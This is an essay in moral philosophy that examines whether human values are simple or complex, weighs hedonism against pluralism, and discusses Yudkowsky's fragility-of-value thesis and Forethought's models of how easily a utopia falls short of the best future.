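Freyer and colleagues stress that taking the lowest figure is an assumption, and that experiments could prove it wrong. They also show that bad things can be more varied than good ones even if we average the features, as long as each feature can be both too low and too high. So the greater variety of bad things is not evidence that one failure is enough to spoil a world. The rule also suits survival better than utopias, since one fatal feature is enough to kill you but a society isn't ruined by one ugly building.

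In this model, what counts as "good" also depends on the comparison. A moderately aggressive dog is bad in a park full of gentle dogs but may be good in a park full of vicious ones. Similarly, a world that meets eight of the ten conditions might be excellent by historical standards but not good enough to accept forever.

Greater variety among bad things fits well with a simple hell, because the more ways a world can be terrible, the more likely it is that at least one of them is easy to describe. A complete list of the ways to ruin a soup would be very long, but a cook who wants to ruin one needs to know only about salt. The same variety makes a good world harder to design, because each further way to fail is another thing to guard against.

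### How much should the worst futures count?

If suffering is simple and happiness is complicated, the worst possible futures might be much worse than the best ones are good. Suppose a given amount of energy could support either 100 units of suffering or 10 units of the varied, sociable happiness that people want. A civilization that used all its energy to produce suffering would then do ten times as much harm as an ideal civilization could do good. If both outcomes were equally likely, we should care far more about preventing the worst than about reaching the best.

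This argument depends on the assumption that anything with a short description takes little computing to run, but a short program can take an enormous amount, as with Yudkowsky's program that re-runs evolution. A complicated life might also be hard to design but easy to copy. How much value a given amount of energy can produce then depends on whether the copies are worth as much as the original. If a thousand identical happy lives are worth a thousand times as much as one, good futures can use energy as efficiently as bad ones. For people who think repetition removes much of the value, a good future needs extra energy for variety, and for people who value real contact, it may also need energy for larger shared worlds.

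Some futures are also much more likely than others, so the best and worst cases are not all that matters. More people try to create good worlds than terrible ones. In the example above, if the ideal civilization were 50 times as likely as the terrible one, its expected good would be five times as large as the terrible one's expected harm. Some people who worry most about extreme suffering accept this and say they are arguing only about how good or bad a future could be.

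Disagreement between moral theories is another reason to worry about hell. Suppose hedonism and pluralism each have a 50 percent chance of being true. A future of pure bliss might be worth 100 under hedonism and 10 under pluralism, which averages 55. A varied utopia might be worth 40 and 100, which averages 70. But a future of constant agony could be worth −100 under both. These numbers are invented, and different theories may not share a scale on which we can compare them. Still, it is easier to find a future that is terrible under every plausible theory than one that is close to the best under all of them.

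Similar asymmetries can arise without pain. Suppose someone creates many people who crave green cubes and gives them all the cubes they want. If satisfied preferences are good in themselves, this is a simple heaven, but it seems pointless to many people. Creating the same people and withholding the cubes seems bad. Some philosophers therefore hold that frustrated preferences make the world worse, but that creating and satisfying new preferences doesn't make it better. This view could be stated as a very short rule, so even a strong asymmetry between good and bad doesn't require complex values.

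Hedonists can reject the asymmetry. Tomasik compares what happens in a suffering mind with what happens in a happy one, and finds that most features of one have a counterpart in the other. For example, pain makes us want to stop something and avoid it in future, while pleasure makes us want to continue it and seek it out again. The hormones and other bodily changes differ, but if the important parts match, a mind could in principle feel pleasure as intense as the worst pain, and a universe of minds feeling such pleasure would be as simple to describe as a universe of agony.

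Human experience may mislead us here, because our worst pains seem stronger than our best pleasures. Tomasik, following Carl Shulman, offers an evolutionary explanation. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in a single moment, for example by being eaten, but even the best single event can bring it only a small part of its reproductive success. Evolution would therefore have favored making the worst pains very intense. An artificial mind need not share this history, so our difficulty in imagining a pleasure that would make up for torture is weak evidence about what is possible.

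Tomasik still gives priority to suffering. He would not press a button that created one person in torture and two in equally intense bliss. He suspects that at least half of people would agree, but has no survey to support this. The philosopher Toby Ord objects to such views. He argues that we should measure how bad an experience is by the sufferer's own scale, just as we shouldn't call mushrooms bad for people who enjoy them. Tomasik replies that a person's scale changes from moment to moment. Someone in extreme agony might give up all future happiness to make it stop, and someone in extreme bliss might accept any amount of future suffering to make it continue. He sees no neutral way to settle the matter, and sides with the person in agony.

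## Are human values complex in themselves, or only on the surface?

The contrast between heaven and hell is large only if a wonderful world needs many separate things. People do want many separate things, but a few basic wants can lead to thousands of others. Someone who wants a boat, a bigger garage and a reliable weather forecast may want them only to go fishing. To find out whether human values are complex, we have to set aside everything people want only as a means to something else, then ask whether a short rule covers what is left.

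### Moore's two goods and Frankena's eighteen

G. E. Moore thought that very few kinds of thing have great intrinsic value. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he says that by far the most valuable things we know of are affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty. But he calls both organic unities, which are wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) introduces the idea with the days of a life. Moore warned against assuming that a life's value is the sum of the values of its days. Two lives might contain equally good days and still differ in value because one gets steadily better and the other steadily worse.

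Moore's own example is Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. He thinks it is very good to be aware of the music and feel the emotion that suits it. Feeling that emotion without being aware of any notes would have little value, if any, and being aware of the music without any emotion would be worth far less than both together. A combination can also be worse than its parts. Feeling the same emotion toward something ugly could be very bad, even though the emotion isn't bad on its own.

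Truth can be part of an organic unity too. Seventy years before Nozick's experience machine, Moore imagined a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, none of which exists. He thought a universe containing only this person would be much worse than one in which the scenery and company were real, partly because the person's belief is false.

If the values of ten ingredients simply added up, you could state them with ten numbers, but if each combination could have its own value, you might need 1,023. An organic unity can also have a very short rule, though, such as "enjoyment counts only if the thing enjoyed is real". So organic unities allow values to be complex but don't show that they are. The best evidence that Moore's theory would take a long time to state is his claim that different emotions suit different kinds of beauty. An exact version would have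 to say which emotion goes with which kind, and unless some principle explained the pairings, listing them could take a whole book.

William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods has 18 groups. Some of them overlap, since "happiness" and "pleasures" have separate entries and harmony appears twice. Yudkowsky cites the list's length as evidence that human values are complex, but he also argues that many of its terms probably have no simple definition that separates the valuable cases from the worthless ones. The second argument seems stronger. Frankena includes pleasures "of all or certain kinds", for instance, without specifying which kinds.

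### Values that conflict, and rules that run out

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some ultimate values conflict and cannot be measured on a common scale. Complete liberty for powerful people may leave everyone else with very little, and a judge who shows mercy may have to give up some justice. Berlin concluded that a perfect world in which all good things exist together is incoherent as well as out of reach.

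If Berlin is right, people will find something missing from every utopia, however well they imagine it. That would explain the failures described earlier, but the explanation requires only two values. Someone who cares only about liberty and equality can face a painful conflict between them in every possible society. Such conflict leads to complexity only if each case has a right balance and there is no short rule for finding it.

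In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick treats the lack of a common measure for different values as a reason to become a hedonist. We often have to decide whether to pursue truth or beauty, and how much pain to accept for either. Sidgwick looked for a systematic way to make these comparisons without using happiness as the standard, and reported that he could neither find nor construct one. This is a fair challenge to pluralists, but needing a common measure doesn't mean that one exists. People can also compare things without a formula, and may be sure that one friend is funnier than another with no idea how to calculate it.

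A pluralist could answer Sidgwick with a table of exchange rates between goods. With ten goods and fixed rates, nine numbers would be enough, so the rule would still be short. It would be long only if the rates depended on the situation in ways that no principle predicts.

John McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979) is the best-known argument that morality is like this. McDowell claims that nobody could write down what virtue requires as a set of rules. However carefully someone drew up the code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. For example, the rule that you should tell your friends the truth would soon need an exception for surprise parties, and then an exception to that exception for a friend who hates surprises. McDowell thinks a kind person gets such cases right by seeing what the situation calls for, without consulting a code.

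A kind person's brain is finite, however, so a complete description of it would be an enormously long rule of sorts. In terms of description length, McDowell's claim is that no much shorter rule would work. The exceptions are weak evidence for this, because hedonists expect them too. If honesty is good only because it usually makes people happier, a lie will be better in many cases, and one short principle will cover them all. To support McDowell's claim, the exceptions would have to have no such principle in common.

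### What evolution left behind

Yudkowsky explains how human values could have become complex. Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies of themselves, and an organism's traits affect selection only by changing that number. In principle, selection could have produced people who cared only about spreading their genes. They would eat because starving people have no children, and they would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets reduced their chances of having children. But *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) points out that people invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

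The essay's explanation is that animals had to act long before any animal could understand reproduction. Eating sugary fruit in autumn helps an animal store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. Early brains couldn't follow that chain of causes, but they could learn from an immediate reward, so selection favored animals that found sugar delicious. Other rewards became attached to nest-building, sex, alliances and helping siblings. When human ancestors later began to reason about the future, they used this ability to get more of what they already liked. Selection works by small changes and can't redesign a whole brain at once, so it could not easily replace all the old rewards with one explicit goal, and humans were left with what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

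This history gives us less reason to expect human values to be simple, but a complicated cause can have a simple effect. Centuries of historical accidents produced the custom of driving on the left, yet the rule itself is simple. Natural selection also gave people urges they would gladly lose. How easily someone gets hooked on gambling depends on intricate facts about their brain, but nobody would include them in a description of that person's ideals.

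A hedonist could accept this whole story. Perhaps evolution gave us many sources of pleasure, such as sugar, sex and friendship, but pleasure is still the only thing we value. The best reply is that people who learn through rewards can come to want the things that triggered the rewards for their own sake. If worried parents were offered a pill that would make them feel certain their missing child was safe, most would rather have the child found, even if the pill felt just as good. This suggests that love for one's children is no longer only a means to pleasure, whatever its origin. But like the complaint about fake friends, it is evidence that we value something besides pleasure, not that we value a great many things.

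*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026), explains human values as layers of "vicarious selectors". The psychologist Donald Campbell coined the term for mechanisms that reject a bad option before natural selection eliminates whoever chose it. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, corrects its mistake without dying of poisoning. Later selectors prevent harm further in advance. Pain makes you pull away from thorns, and foresight keeps you from stepping into the bush. Heylighen argues that people still have all these layers, from immune reactions to social norms, and that the brain never combines their outputs into a single score.

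Heylighen adds that most of our values are implicit, so we rely on them without knowing it and can't write them down. He also thinks their number grows without limit once we start reflecting on them. Someone buying a product might consider its price, safety, beauty, reliability, size and effect on the environment, and whether they want to support the seller. Even with only 24 criteria, nobody could say exactly how to weigh them.

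Shopping isn't a good test of intrinsic value, though. People care about price because they could spend the money on something else, and about reliability because they want the product to work. A hedonist, who values only pleasure for its own sake, would consider much the same things when choosing a washing machine. Heylighen's claim about implicit values is more important. If it's right, the things people mention when they criticize a utopia are a small sample of what they care about. But the values we can't state may still be few. Native speakers follow many rules of grammar they can't state, and linguists sometimes find that one principle explains several of them.

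### How a short list can produce a long one

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that the "irreducible complexity" of human values is a myth. He starts with a list of things people value that is as varied as Frankena's: fast cars, burgers, free speech, national holidays, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem. But he thinks many such values follow from more basic ones together with beliefs about the world.

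His example is Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination only because she doesn't want the flu. In general, he suggests, the value of an outcome o to a person is:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and each impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of something else. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and staying well at 0. If the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent, her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so the vaccination is worth 6 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. The vaccination has an r of zero in both cases.

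We could write a similar rule for description length. For someone who reasons consistently, with c a small constant:

K(everything the person wants) ≤ K(what they want for its own sake) + K(their beliefs) + c

A person with one basic want and a detailed picture of the world could therefore have a huge number of other wants. A list of those wants would be long mostly because of the person's beliefs. Someone designing a utopia for them would need to know a great deal about how the world works but very little about ethics.

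De Font-Reaulx's evidence is that we can predict what strangers value. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from more basic values that the cousin probably has, such as health. That inference seems right, but two people with identical and very complex values could also predict each other well, just as two people who have memorized the same long poem can finish each other's lines. So success at predicting strangers shows that people's values are similar or connected, but not how many basic values they have.

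He also cites neuroscience research that explains motivation as calculation in a common currency of subjective value. This seems to conflict with Heylighen's claim that the brain never computes a single score. But even if de Font-Reaulx is right about the brain, a common currency doesn't imply a single good, because many different things can be valued in the same currency, as a shop's products are all priced in dollars.

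The argument therefore refutes the view that all our values are independent of one another, but defenders of complexity needn't hold that view. Yudkowsky's thesis is about the complexity of what people value for its own sake, or in this notation, how long it takes to specify r. De Font-Reaulx leaves that question open, though he thinks the evidence is against r simply measuring pleasure and pain.

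### The hedonist explanation

Hedonists think that r does measure pleasure and pain, and that Frankena listed good ways of getting pleasure. *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), a workshop paper by the philosopher Roger Crisp, makes this easier to accept by separating the task of listing what is good for people from the task of explaining what makes those things good. A hedonist can list the enjoyment of Jane Austen's syntax, of friendship and of many other things, as long as the explanation is the same for each.

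Sidgwick's evidence is that people praise knowledge, beauty and freedom roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. They honor science more when its results are useful. When people seriously dispute whether some kind of research is legitimate, as they did with experiments on live animals in his day, both sides argue about its effects on happiness and suffering. Sidgwick expects that we would say even virtue had gone too far if someone pursued it so fanatically that everyone became miserable.

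But people with different values tend to argue from the values they share, and nearly everyone agrees that suffering is bad. A scientist who thought knowledge was good in itself would still be wise to talk about cures. The proportions also don't hold in every case, since nearly half of the students in Weijers's experiment wanted a real life for Boris even if he would enjoy it much less.

Sidgwick can explain why people would resist hedonism even if it were true. The word "pleasure" makes them think of food and sex, and they confuse hedonism with selfishness. More importantly, Sidgwick thinks, as Mill did, that people tend to be happier when they aim at something else, such as truth or beauty. If so, we would expect people to have sincere non-hedonist intuitions whether or not hedonism is true, so these intuitions are only weak evidence against it. Sidgwick's explanation doesn't provide evidence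 for hedonism, however.

We can also test the other goods by taking the pleasure away from them. Crisp imagines a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and has every virtue, but enjoys none of it. He doubts that her life is of any value to her. Sidgwick relies on a similar test when he says that, on calm reflection, he finds no ultimate value in such things apart from the conscious experience that goes with them.

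In *Hedonism*, an earlier chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore objects that Sidgwick frames the question unfairly. Even if knowledge is worthless without any feeling, it may add value when combined with feeling, so it doesn't follow that the feeling has all the value. Crisp anticipates this reply and asks why appreciation can't add value alone if it can add value alongside enjoyment. Moore would answer that some things have value only in combination. Crisp's question is a reason to prefer the tidier theory, but it doesn't show that Moore's is false.

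Hedonism may also be less simple than it looks. Crisp describes a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster, which consists of mild pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. If only the total amount of pleasure matters, a long enough oyster life must be better than Haydn's. Crisp tries to avoid this conclusion by pointing out that people enjoy experiences for their qualities. Someone who loves *Pride and Prejudice* for its wit might say that no amount of cold lemonade could give them as much enjoyment. But then an exact account of how enjoyable an experience is might have to cover wit, syntax and character, and hedonists could need much of Frankena's list just to measure pleasure.

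Whether that happens depends on what pleasure is. In the 2003 paper, a pleasure is any experience that a person wants because of how it feels, and people want very different experiences. In the published version, *Hedonism reconsidered* (2006), Crisp returned to the traditional view that all enjoyment shares a special feeling. That view gives hedonism its best chance of being a short theory.

### Reasons to distrust the other intuitions

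Most people think a life of real achievement is better than an identical experience in a machine. In the 2003 paper, Crisp suggests that the origin of this belief is a reason to doubt it. Early hunters who achieved more probably got more food and higher status, so people may have learned to prize achievement for reasons that have nothing to do with whether it is good. He also asks why Mozart's achievements should matter more than those of a mouse who did exceptionally well by the standards of mice.

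Crisp admits that pleasure has an evolutionary history too. He thinks its value depends less on other people's opinions, because all human beings have sought pleasure and avoided pain. But all human societies have also valued the company of other people, so this test would keep at least one more item on the list. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp says that hedonism's fault, if it has one, is that it leaves out other values, and that philosophers could always have made this point without an experience machine.

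Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, has a more ambitious argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. When people disagree about morality, at least one of them is wrong.
2. People disagree about morality a great deal, so there is a great deal of moral error.
3. The usual ways of forming moral beliefs are therefore unreliable, and we should give up beliefs that rest on them.
4. Introspection is reliable about what our experiences are like, and it tells us that pleasure is good.
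5. So we should keep the belief that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from it, and give up our other moral beliefs.

To show how deep the disagreement goes, Sinhababu cites a scene in the *Odyssey* in which Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. The poem treats this as a small part of a happy ending. Sinhababu compares our knowledge of pleasure to our knowledge of color. When you look at a lemon, you can tell that your experience of yellow is bright, and when you enjoy something, you can tell in much the same way that the experience is good. He adds that evolution would have made introspection reliable, because animals that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have died.

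In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that we have a special, direct awareness of our own experiences, but he denies that this helps the hedonist. If goodness is something beyond the natural world, then awareness of pleasure is only awareness of another natural thing, and we still need some other way to find out that it is good. If goodness is itself a natural property, we have to work out which one, and feeling pleasure vividly doesn't rule out goodness in knowledge or freedom as well.

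This objection seems right. You can tell by introspection that an experience feels good, but whether the world is better for containing it is a further question, and people who disagree about that may be having exactly the same feeling. Sinhababu defends the step from feeling good to being good only by sketching a theory of how moral feelings represent moral facts, and he leaves the full defense of it for another time. That theory also has to withstand the argument from disagreement among philosophers that he uses against everyone else's moral beliefs.

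Even if the argument worked, it would only shorten the list of goods we know about. Other things could still be good even if we had no reliable way to detect their value. In the longer paper, Sinhababu says that we should doubt other moral facts rather than reject them. His *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* goes further and concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing, which doesn't follow from the unreliability of our other beliefs.

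### What is wrong with having simple values?

The programmer Wei Dai accepts that evolution gave people many drives, but doubts that this refutes someone who thinks their own values are simple. If a person's values are whatever they would endorse after careful reflection, many of their present drives may be mere behavior that they would discard. Dai, for example, gets bored but often wishes he didn't. When he asks himself why a future without boredom seems unattractive, he finds that he dislikes things that look too easy. He suspects this dislike has more to do with showing others that he likes a challenge, and he doesn't want to base his ideals on that.

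Defenders of complexity can reply that simple values are unlikely from the start, because the brain is complicated and nobody designed it to serve a simple principle. Dai answers that some of the brain's complexity is clearly irrelevant to what we value, as with gambling, so we need an argument that reflection would keep much of the rest. This seems a good answer, because people who reflect look for reasons and try to make their judgments consistent.

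A better reply is that some values make people want to keep them. People who love their children won't easily reason their way out of that love, because they would see losing it as a disaster. Prejudices can persist in the same way, so the fact that a value would survive reflection may not be a strong reason to endorse it. But this persistence does make it more likely that reflection would leave most people with several values.

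People may also reach different conclusions on reflection depending on where they start. Someone who fears losing something precious will be suspicious of each simplification, while someone who already prefers a simpler set of values will look for ones to discard. Both could reflect sincerely for years and end up further apart than they began. In that case, whether human values are complex would have no general answer, because it would depend on the person.

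Even people who are sure they are utilitarians still have to decide whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, whether to maximize total or average happiness, how to compare infinite worlds, and what counts as pleasure. A computer program doesn't obviously feel ten times better because it stores a number ten times as large. If there were ten such questions, each with two possible answers, there would be 1,024 versions of utilitarianism, and a designer who chose the wrong one might build a terrible world. But once we had defined the options, recording the right answers would take only ten bits, so a person's values can be short to write down and still very hard to find.

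### Is simplicity a virtue in ethics?

Scientists prefer simple theories partly because complicated ones can fit the errors in the data. If you measure ten points along a line with slight errors, you can draw an elaborate curve through all ten, but a straight line will usually predict the next point better. If moral intuitions are error-prone measurements of a moral truth, hedonists can defend their simple theory on the same grounds, because a theory that makes room for every intuition will probably include some of our mistakes.

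The advice works less well if there is no truth beyond what people value. In that case, leaving friendship out of a description of your values to make the theory neater makes the description less accurate, just as straightening an irregular coastline makes a map less accurate.

There is also less evidence that simple theories do well in ethics. Yudkowsky thinks factual reasoning has a simple core. Human brains evolved to answer questions such as where to find fruit and which snakes are poisonous, but people also used them to work out how the planets move. He thinks this was possible because a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, work for all such questions. He sees no similar core in ethics, so someone who gets many familiar moral cases right may go wrong on a new one. He may be right, but it is hard to check. Astronomers could look at the sky to see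 whether a planet was where a theory predicted, but we have no comparable way to check a moral theory's answer about a new case.

### What the answer depends on

How much weight this evidence deserves depends on metaethics, which asks what moral claims are about and how we could know whether they are true. If a thing's value depends entirely on people's present attitudes, then messy attitudes are direct evidence of complex values, because a theory of value has nothing else to describe. If value depends instead on the attitudes people would have after reflection, their present attitudes are only a starting point, and Dai's question becomes important.

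If attitudes determine value, the evolutionary story helps explain why our values are complex. But if value doesn't depend on attitudes at all, our reactions are only fallible signs of it, and the same story gives us a reason to doubt that our many desires track what is good. Anyone who uses evolution to defend complexity therefore has to be careful about also claiming that human values are objectively correct.

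People who agree that value is objective can still disagree about whether it is simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore and Sidgwick both thought that moral facts are objective and not part of the natural world, but Sidgwick was a hedonist and Moore was not. Carlsmith worries that if goodness has no effect on the natural world, we would have the same intuitions even if the only good thing were eating bricks. That undermines the evidence for Sidgwick's short list of goods as much as the evidence for Moore's longer one.

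Sinhababu's argument, on the other hand, requires value to be objective. Its first step is that someone must be wrong in every moral disagreement. If I value solitude and you value company, and there is no further fact about which is better, neither of us has made a mistake, and our disagreement is no reason to distrust either of us. Sinhababu explicitly sets aside views on which value isn't objective.

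Whichever view is true, attitudes matter when designing a utopia that people would accept forever, because acceptance is an attitude. Even if hedonism were objectively true and a designer built a perfect hedonist world, parents who wanted their real children, and not just the feeling of having them, would still turn it down.

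## How much is lost if a utopia gets one thing wrong?

Parents would say a utopia had got one thing wrong if it gave them the feeling of having their children but not the children themselves. Some mistakes like this might lose a hundredth of the utopia's potential value, and others nearly all of it. Yudkowsky illustrates the fragility thesis with a friend's phone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90 percent similar to your friend.

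Comparing a utopia to a phone number makes the thesis clear but gives no reason to believe it. Phone companies assign numbers arbitrarily, so people with neighboring numbers have nothing in common. A choir missing one of its ten singers still sounds much like the full choir, unless the missing singer is the soloist. We need to look at particular omissions to decide whether a utopia is more like a phone number or a choir.

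### Futures with one value missing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines powerful minds that have almost all human values and shape the whole future to suit themselves. One lacks only boredom, so it works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about anything. It feels as if it has made an important discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third has every human value except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

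He thinks all three futures would be nearly worthless, and concludes that "a single blow" can shatter all value, though he grants that not every blow would. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values it would be worst to lose, and adds that we might even want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few. That is much milder than the phone number comparison, because it suggests that a designer could get a handful of values right, miss many others, and still produce something good. But even these values may be harder to state than they look. "Avoid repetition" isn't quite the right rule for boredom, for example, because breathing is repetitive and nobody wants to get bored with it.

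How much value a future without boredom loses depends, as with copies of a happy life, on what a repeat is worth. If every repeat is worth as much as the original, nothing is lost, but if repeats add nothing, nearly all the value is lost. Many people lean toward the second answer, but Carlsmith says that some of his friends have values on which endless repetition, or life in an experience machine, would be fine. Yudkowsky's cases persuade only people who already agree with him about what each future lacks.

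Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind would have no reason to see its endless repetition as pointless. Any agent looking for the best option should explore for a while and then stick with the best one it has found. He thinks the human desire for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of how we evolved, and that a mind without it wouldn't be making a mistake by its own standards. This argument is weaker if there are objective facts about value that any intelligent mind could discover and would care about.

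He also answers people who say that the future needn't share our values. He would be happy with a galactic civilization full of strange beings whose lives he could never understand. But wanting a wonderfully strange future is itself a human value, and he argues that if nobody wants one, nobody will work to bring it about. In that case, he expects something dull, such as a universe full of paperclips.

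The mind that lacks boredom doesn't object to repeating itself, so no one in its future would push for change. But if a committee designed a utopia for human beings and forgot about variety, the residents would still get bored and complain. They could do something about it only if the designers had left them the power to change things.

### Multiplying and averaging

Forethought has a simple model of how one flaw could do so much damage. Give a future a score between 0 and 1 for each of N features, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and let its value be all the scores multiplied together:

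V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

Forethought then draws each score at random, independently of the others, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each score is 1/2 on average, so the average value of a future is (1/2)ᴺ, which shrinks quickly as N grows. The table shows what happens with five features when we multiply their scores, and when we average them instead.

| | Multiply the scores | Average the scores |
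|---|---|---|
| Mean value of a future | 0.03 (1/32) | 0.50 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.59 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Share of futures with at least half the 99.9th-percentile value | 1.6% | 69% |
| A future with four scores of 1 and one of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

Forethought treats the future at the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible one in this model. Fewer than 2 percent of futures are at least half as good as that if we multiply, compared with more than two-thirds if we average. The last row describes a utopia that is perfect in four ways and very bad in one. It loses 90 percent of its value if we multiply and 18 percent if we average.

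Small faults also cause large losses when we multiply enough of them. A future that scored 0.9 on all five features would be worth 0.59, and one that scored 0.9 on twenty features would be worth 0.12.

Forethought supports the multiplying rule with the example of someone who has money, good relationships and excellent physical health but also severe depression. Their wellbeing may be much closer to a typical person's than to that of the people whose lives go best. This seems right for depression, which can spoil almost everything else. But someone who has no ear for music misses a real good and can still have a wonderful life. Perhaps a few goods multiply and the rest add up, in which case a utopia's designer needs to know which are which.

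Forethought also points out that, on many moral views, a single grave flaw already removes much of the present world's value. For opponents of abortion, that flaw is the more than 70 million abortions a year, and for environmentalists it is the destruction of species and ecosystems. Forethought suggests that the suffering of tens of billions of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People clearly judge whole societies by one flaw, but these flaws are mostly bad things that are present rather than good things that are missing. Subtracting the bad from the good would therefore explain the judgments as well as multiplying does.

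An obvious objection, therefore, is that the model assumes the point in dispute. If goods multiply, one low score makes the whole utopia's value low, but someone who thinks utopias are robust will deny that goods multiply. Some people would much rather have the flawed utopia in the last row than a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the perfect one and a 90 percent chance of extinction. By Forethought's test of gambles, they value the flawed utopia at well above 0.1.

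The scores also probably wouldn't be independent. A society wise enough to treat animals well would be more likely to treat digital minds well. If all five scores always matched, about 13 percent of futures would be at least half as good as the best, instead of 1.6 percent.

Another problem is that the model can't represent futures worse than extinction, because the lowest possible value is zero. Letting the scores go below zero wouldn't help. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a future that was cruel to both animals and digital minds could come out as good. We need some other rule for bad things.

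"Losing most of the value" here means falling far short of what was possible, and a future that does so can still be wonderful. If the best feasible future contained a trillion trillion joyful lives, a future with a tenth of that value could contain far more joy than all of human history so far. Forethought accepts that futures well short of the best might be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms".

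### Easygoing and fussy views

Forethought has another argument that near-best futures are a narrow target, and this one doesn't assume that goods multiply. It asks how likely the future is to be at least half as valuable as the best feasible one if nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about whatever is best. A moral view is fussy if, by its standards, the chance is very low, say below 1 percent. The higher the chance, the more easygoing the view. Forethought considers only views on which we can compare any two futures and put their values on one scale, which excludes Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure.

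Many moral views are linear in resources, which means that using twice as many galaxies equally well is twice as good. The total view in population ethics is the best-known example. On a linear view, a mostly great future has to use most of the resources within reach in nearly the best way.

The second condition is demanding because some uses of matter and energy may produce far more value than nearly all others. Forethought quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Forethought suspects that the two writers were exaggerating and calls such surveys preliminary.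 But human brains are very similar, so if the best human experiences differ this much, the experiences of other kinds of mind could differ far more. A civilization that filled the universe with merely happy people might then miss most of the value it could have had.

Values don't have to be complex to be this fussy. A hedonist who wants as much total pleasure as possible follows a simple rule but is extremely fussy. On a linear view, the value of a future is the sum of the values of its parts, so the best future repeats the most efficient arrangement as many times as possible. Forethought says this arrangement could be as large as a planet with a long history, or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. So on some fussy views, repeating one best experience forever, which Yudkowsky presents as a disaster, is close to the ideal.

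Linear views also imply that we should take gambles most people would refuse. On these views, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia that stays in our solar system. To avoid this, some people say that value has an upper limit, so that past some point, more good things add very little. Forethought argues that most of these bounded views are not easygoing either, although an upper limit might seem to let even a modest civilization get close to the best possible value.

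If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, it makes almost no difference in practice. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilizations, so anything humanity does changes its total value only slightly. Over such a small range the value curve is nearly straight, so value still grows roughly in proportion to the resources we use well.

The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. It then matters whether we add up goods and bads separately or together. To see why, let one unit be the amount of good in a flourishing star system, and suppose that x units of good are worth

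b(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

with negative x for bads. The formula is only an illustration. It approaches 1 when x is very large and −1 when x is very negative, and b(1) is 0.5, so one flourishing star system already counts as mostly great. Now imagine a civilization that fills all 10²² stars within reach, where one star system is as bad as each of the others is good. If we apply the limit to the goods and the bads separately and then add the results, we get:

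b(10²²) + b(−1) ≈ 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

One bad star system in 10²² halves the value of the universe within our reach, and a second would lower the total to about 0.33. Forethought gives a similar example, in which a future is no longer mostly great if one part in 10²² goes to bad ends. An even smaller part would be enough if suffering weighs more than happiness, or if there is no limit to how bad things can get.

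The bad star system hardly matters if we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit, because b(10²² − 1) is still almost exactly 1. Forethought considers this narrow class of views easygoing. They set a fairly low upper limit on value and apply it to the difference humanity makes, after subtracting the bads from the goods.

Forethought finds these views implausible, partly because a tiny change can greatly alter a future's total value. If half the star systems were flourishing and half were hellish, the total would be b(0) = 0, the same as extinction. One more flourishing star system would raise it to b(1) = 0.5, a mostly great future, even though trillions of hellish star systems would remain. If the views also set no lower limit on a future's value, or a very low one, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one, and people who hold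 these views may have to prefer extinction.

These are good objections, but easygoing people may judge a civilization by the share of its members whose lives go well, in which case one bad star system in 10²² would barely change their judgment. This view implies that creating any number of miserable lives is fine as long as enough happy ones come with them, which is uncomfortable. But it is also uncomfortable to say that one bad star system wipes out half the value of all the others, so the easygoing view isn't clearly the less plausible of the two.

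Being unsure which of these views is right can also commit someone to accepting a large risk of extinction. Suppose they give equal weight to three views, an unbounded one on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future and two bounded ones on which it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so they should prefer a 54 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 46 percent chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

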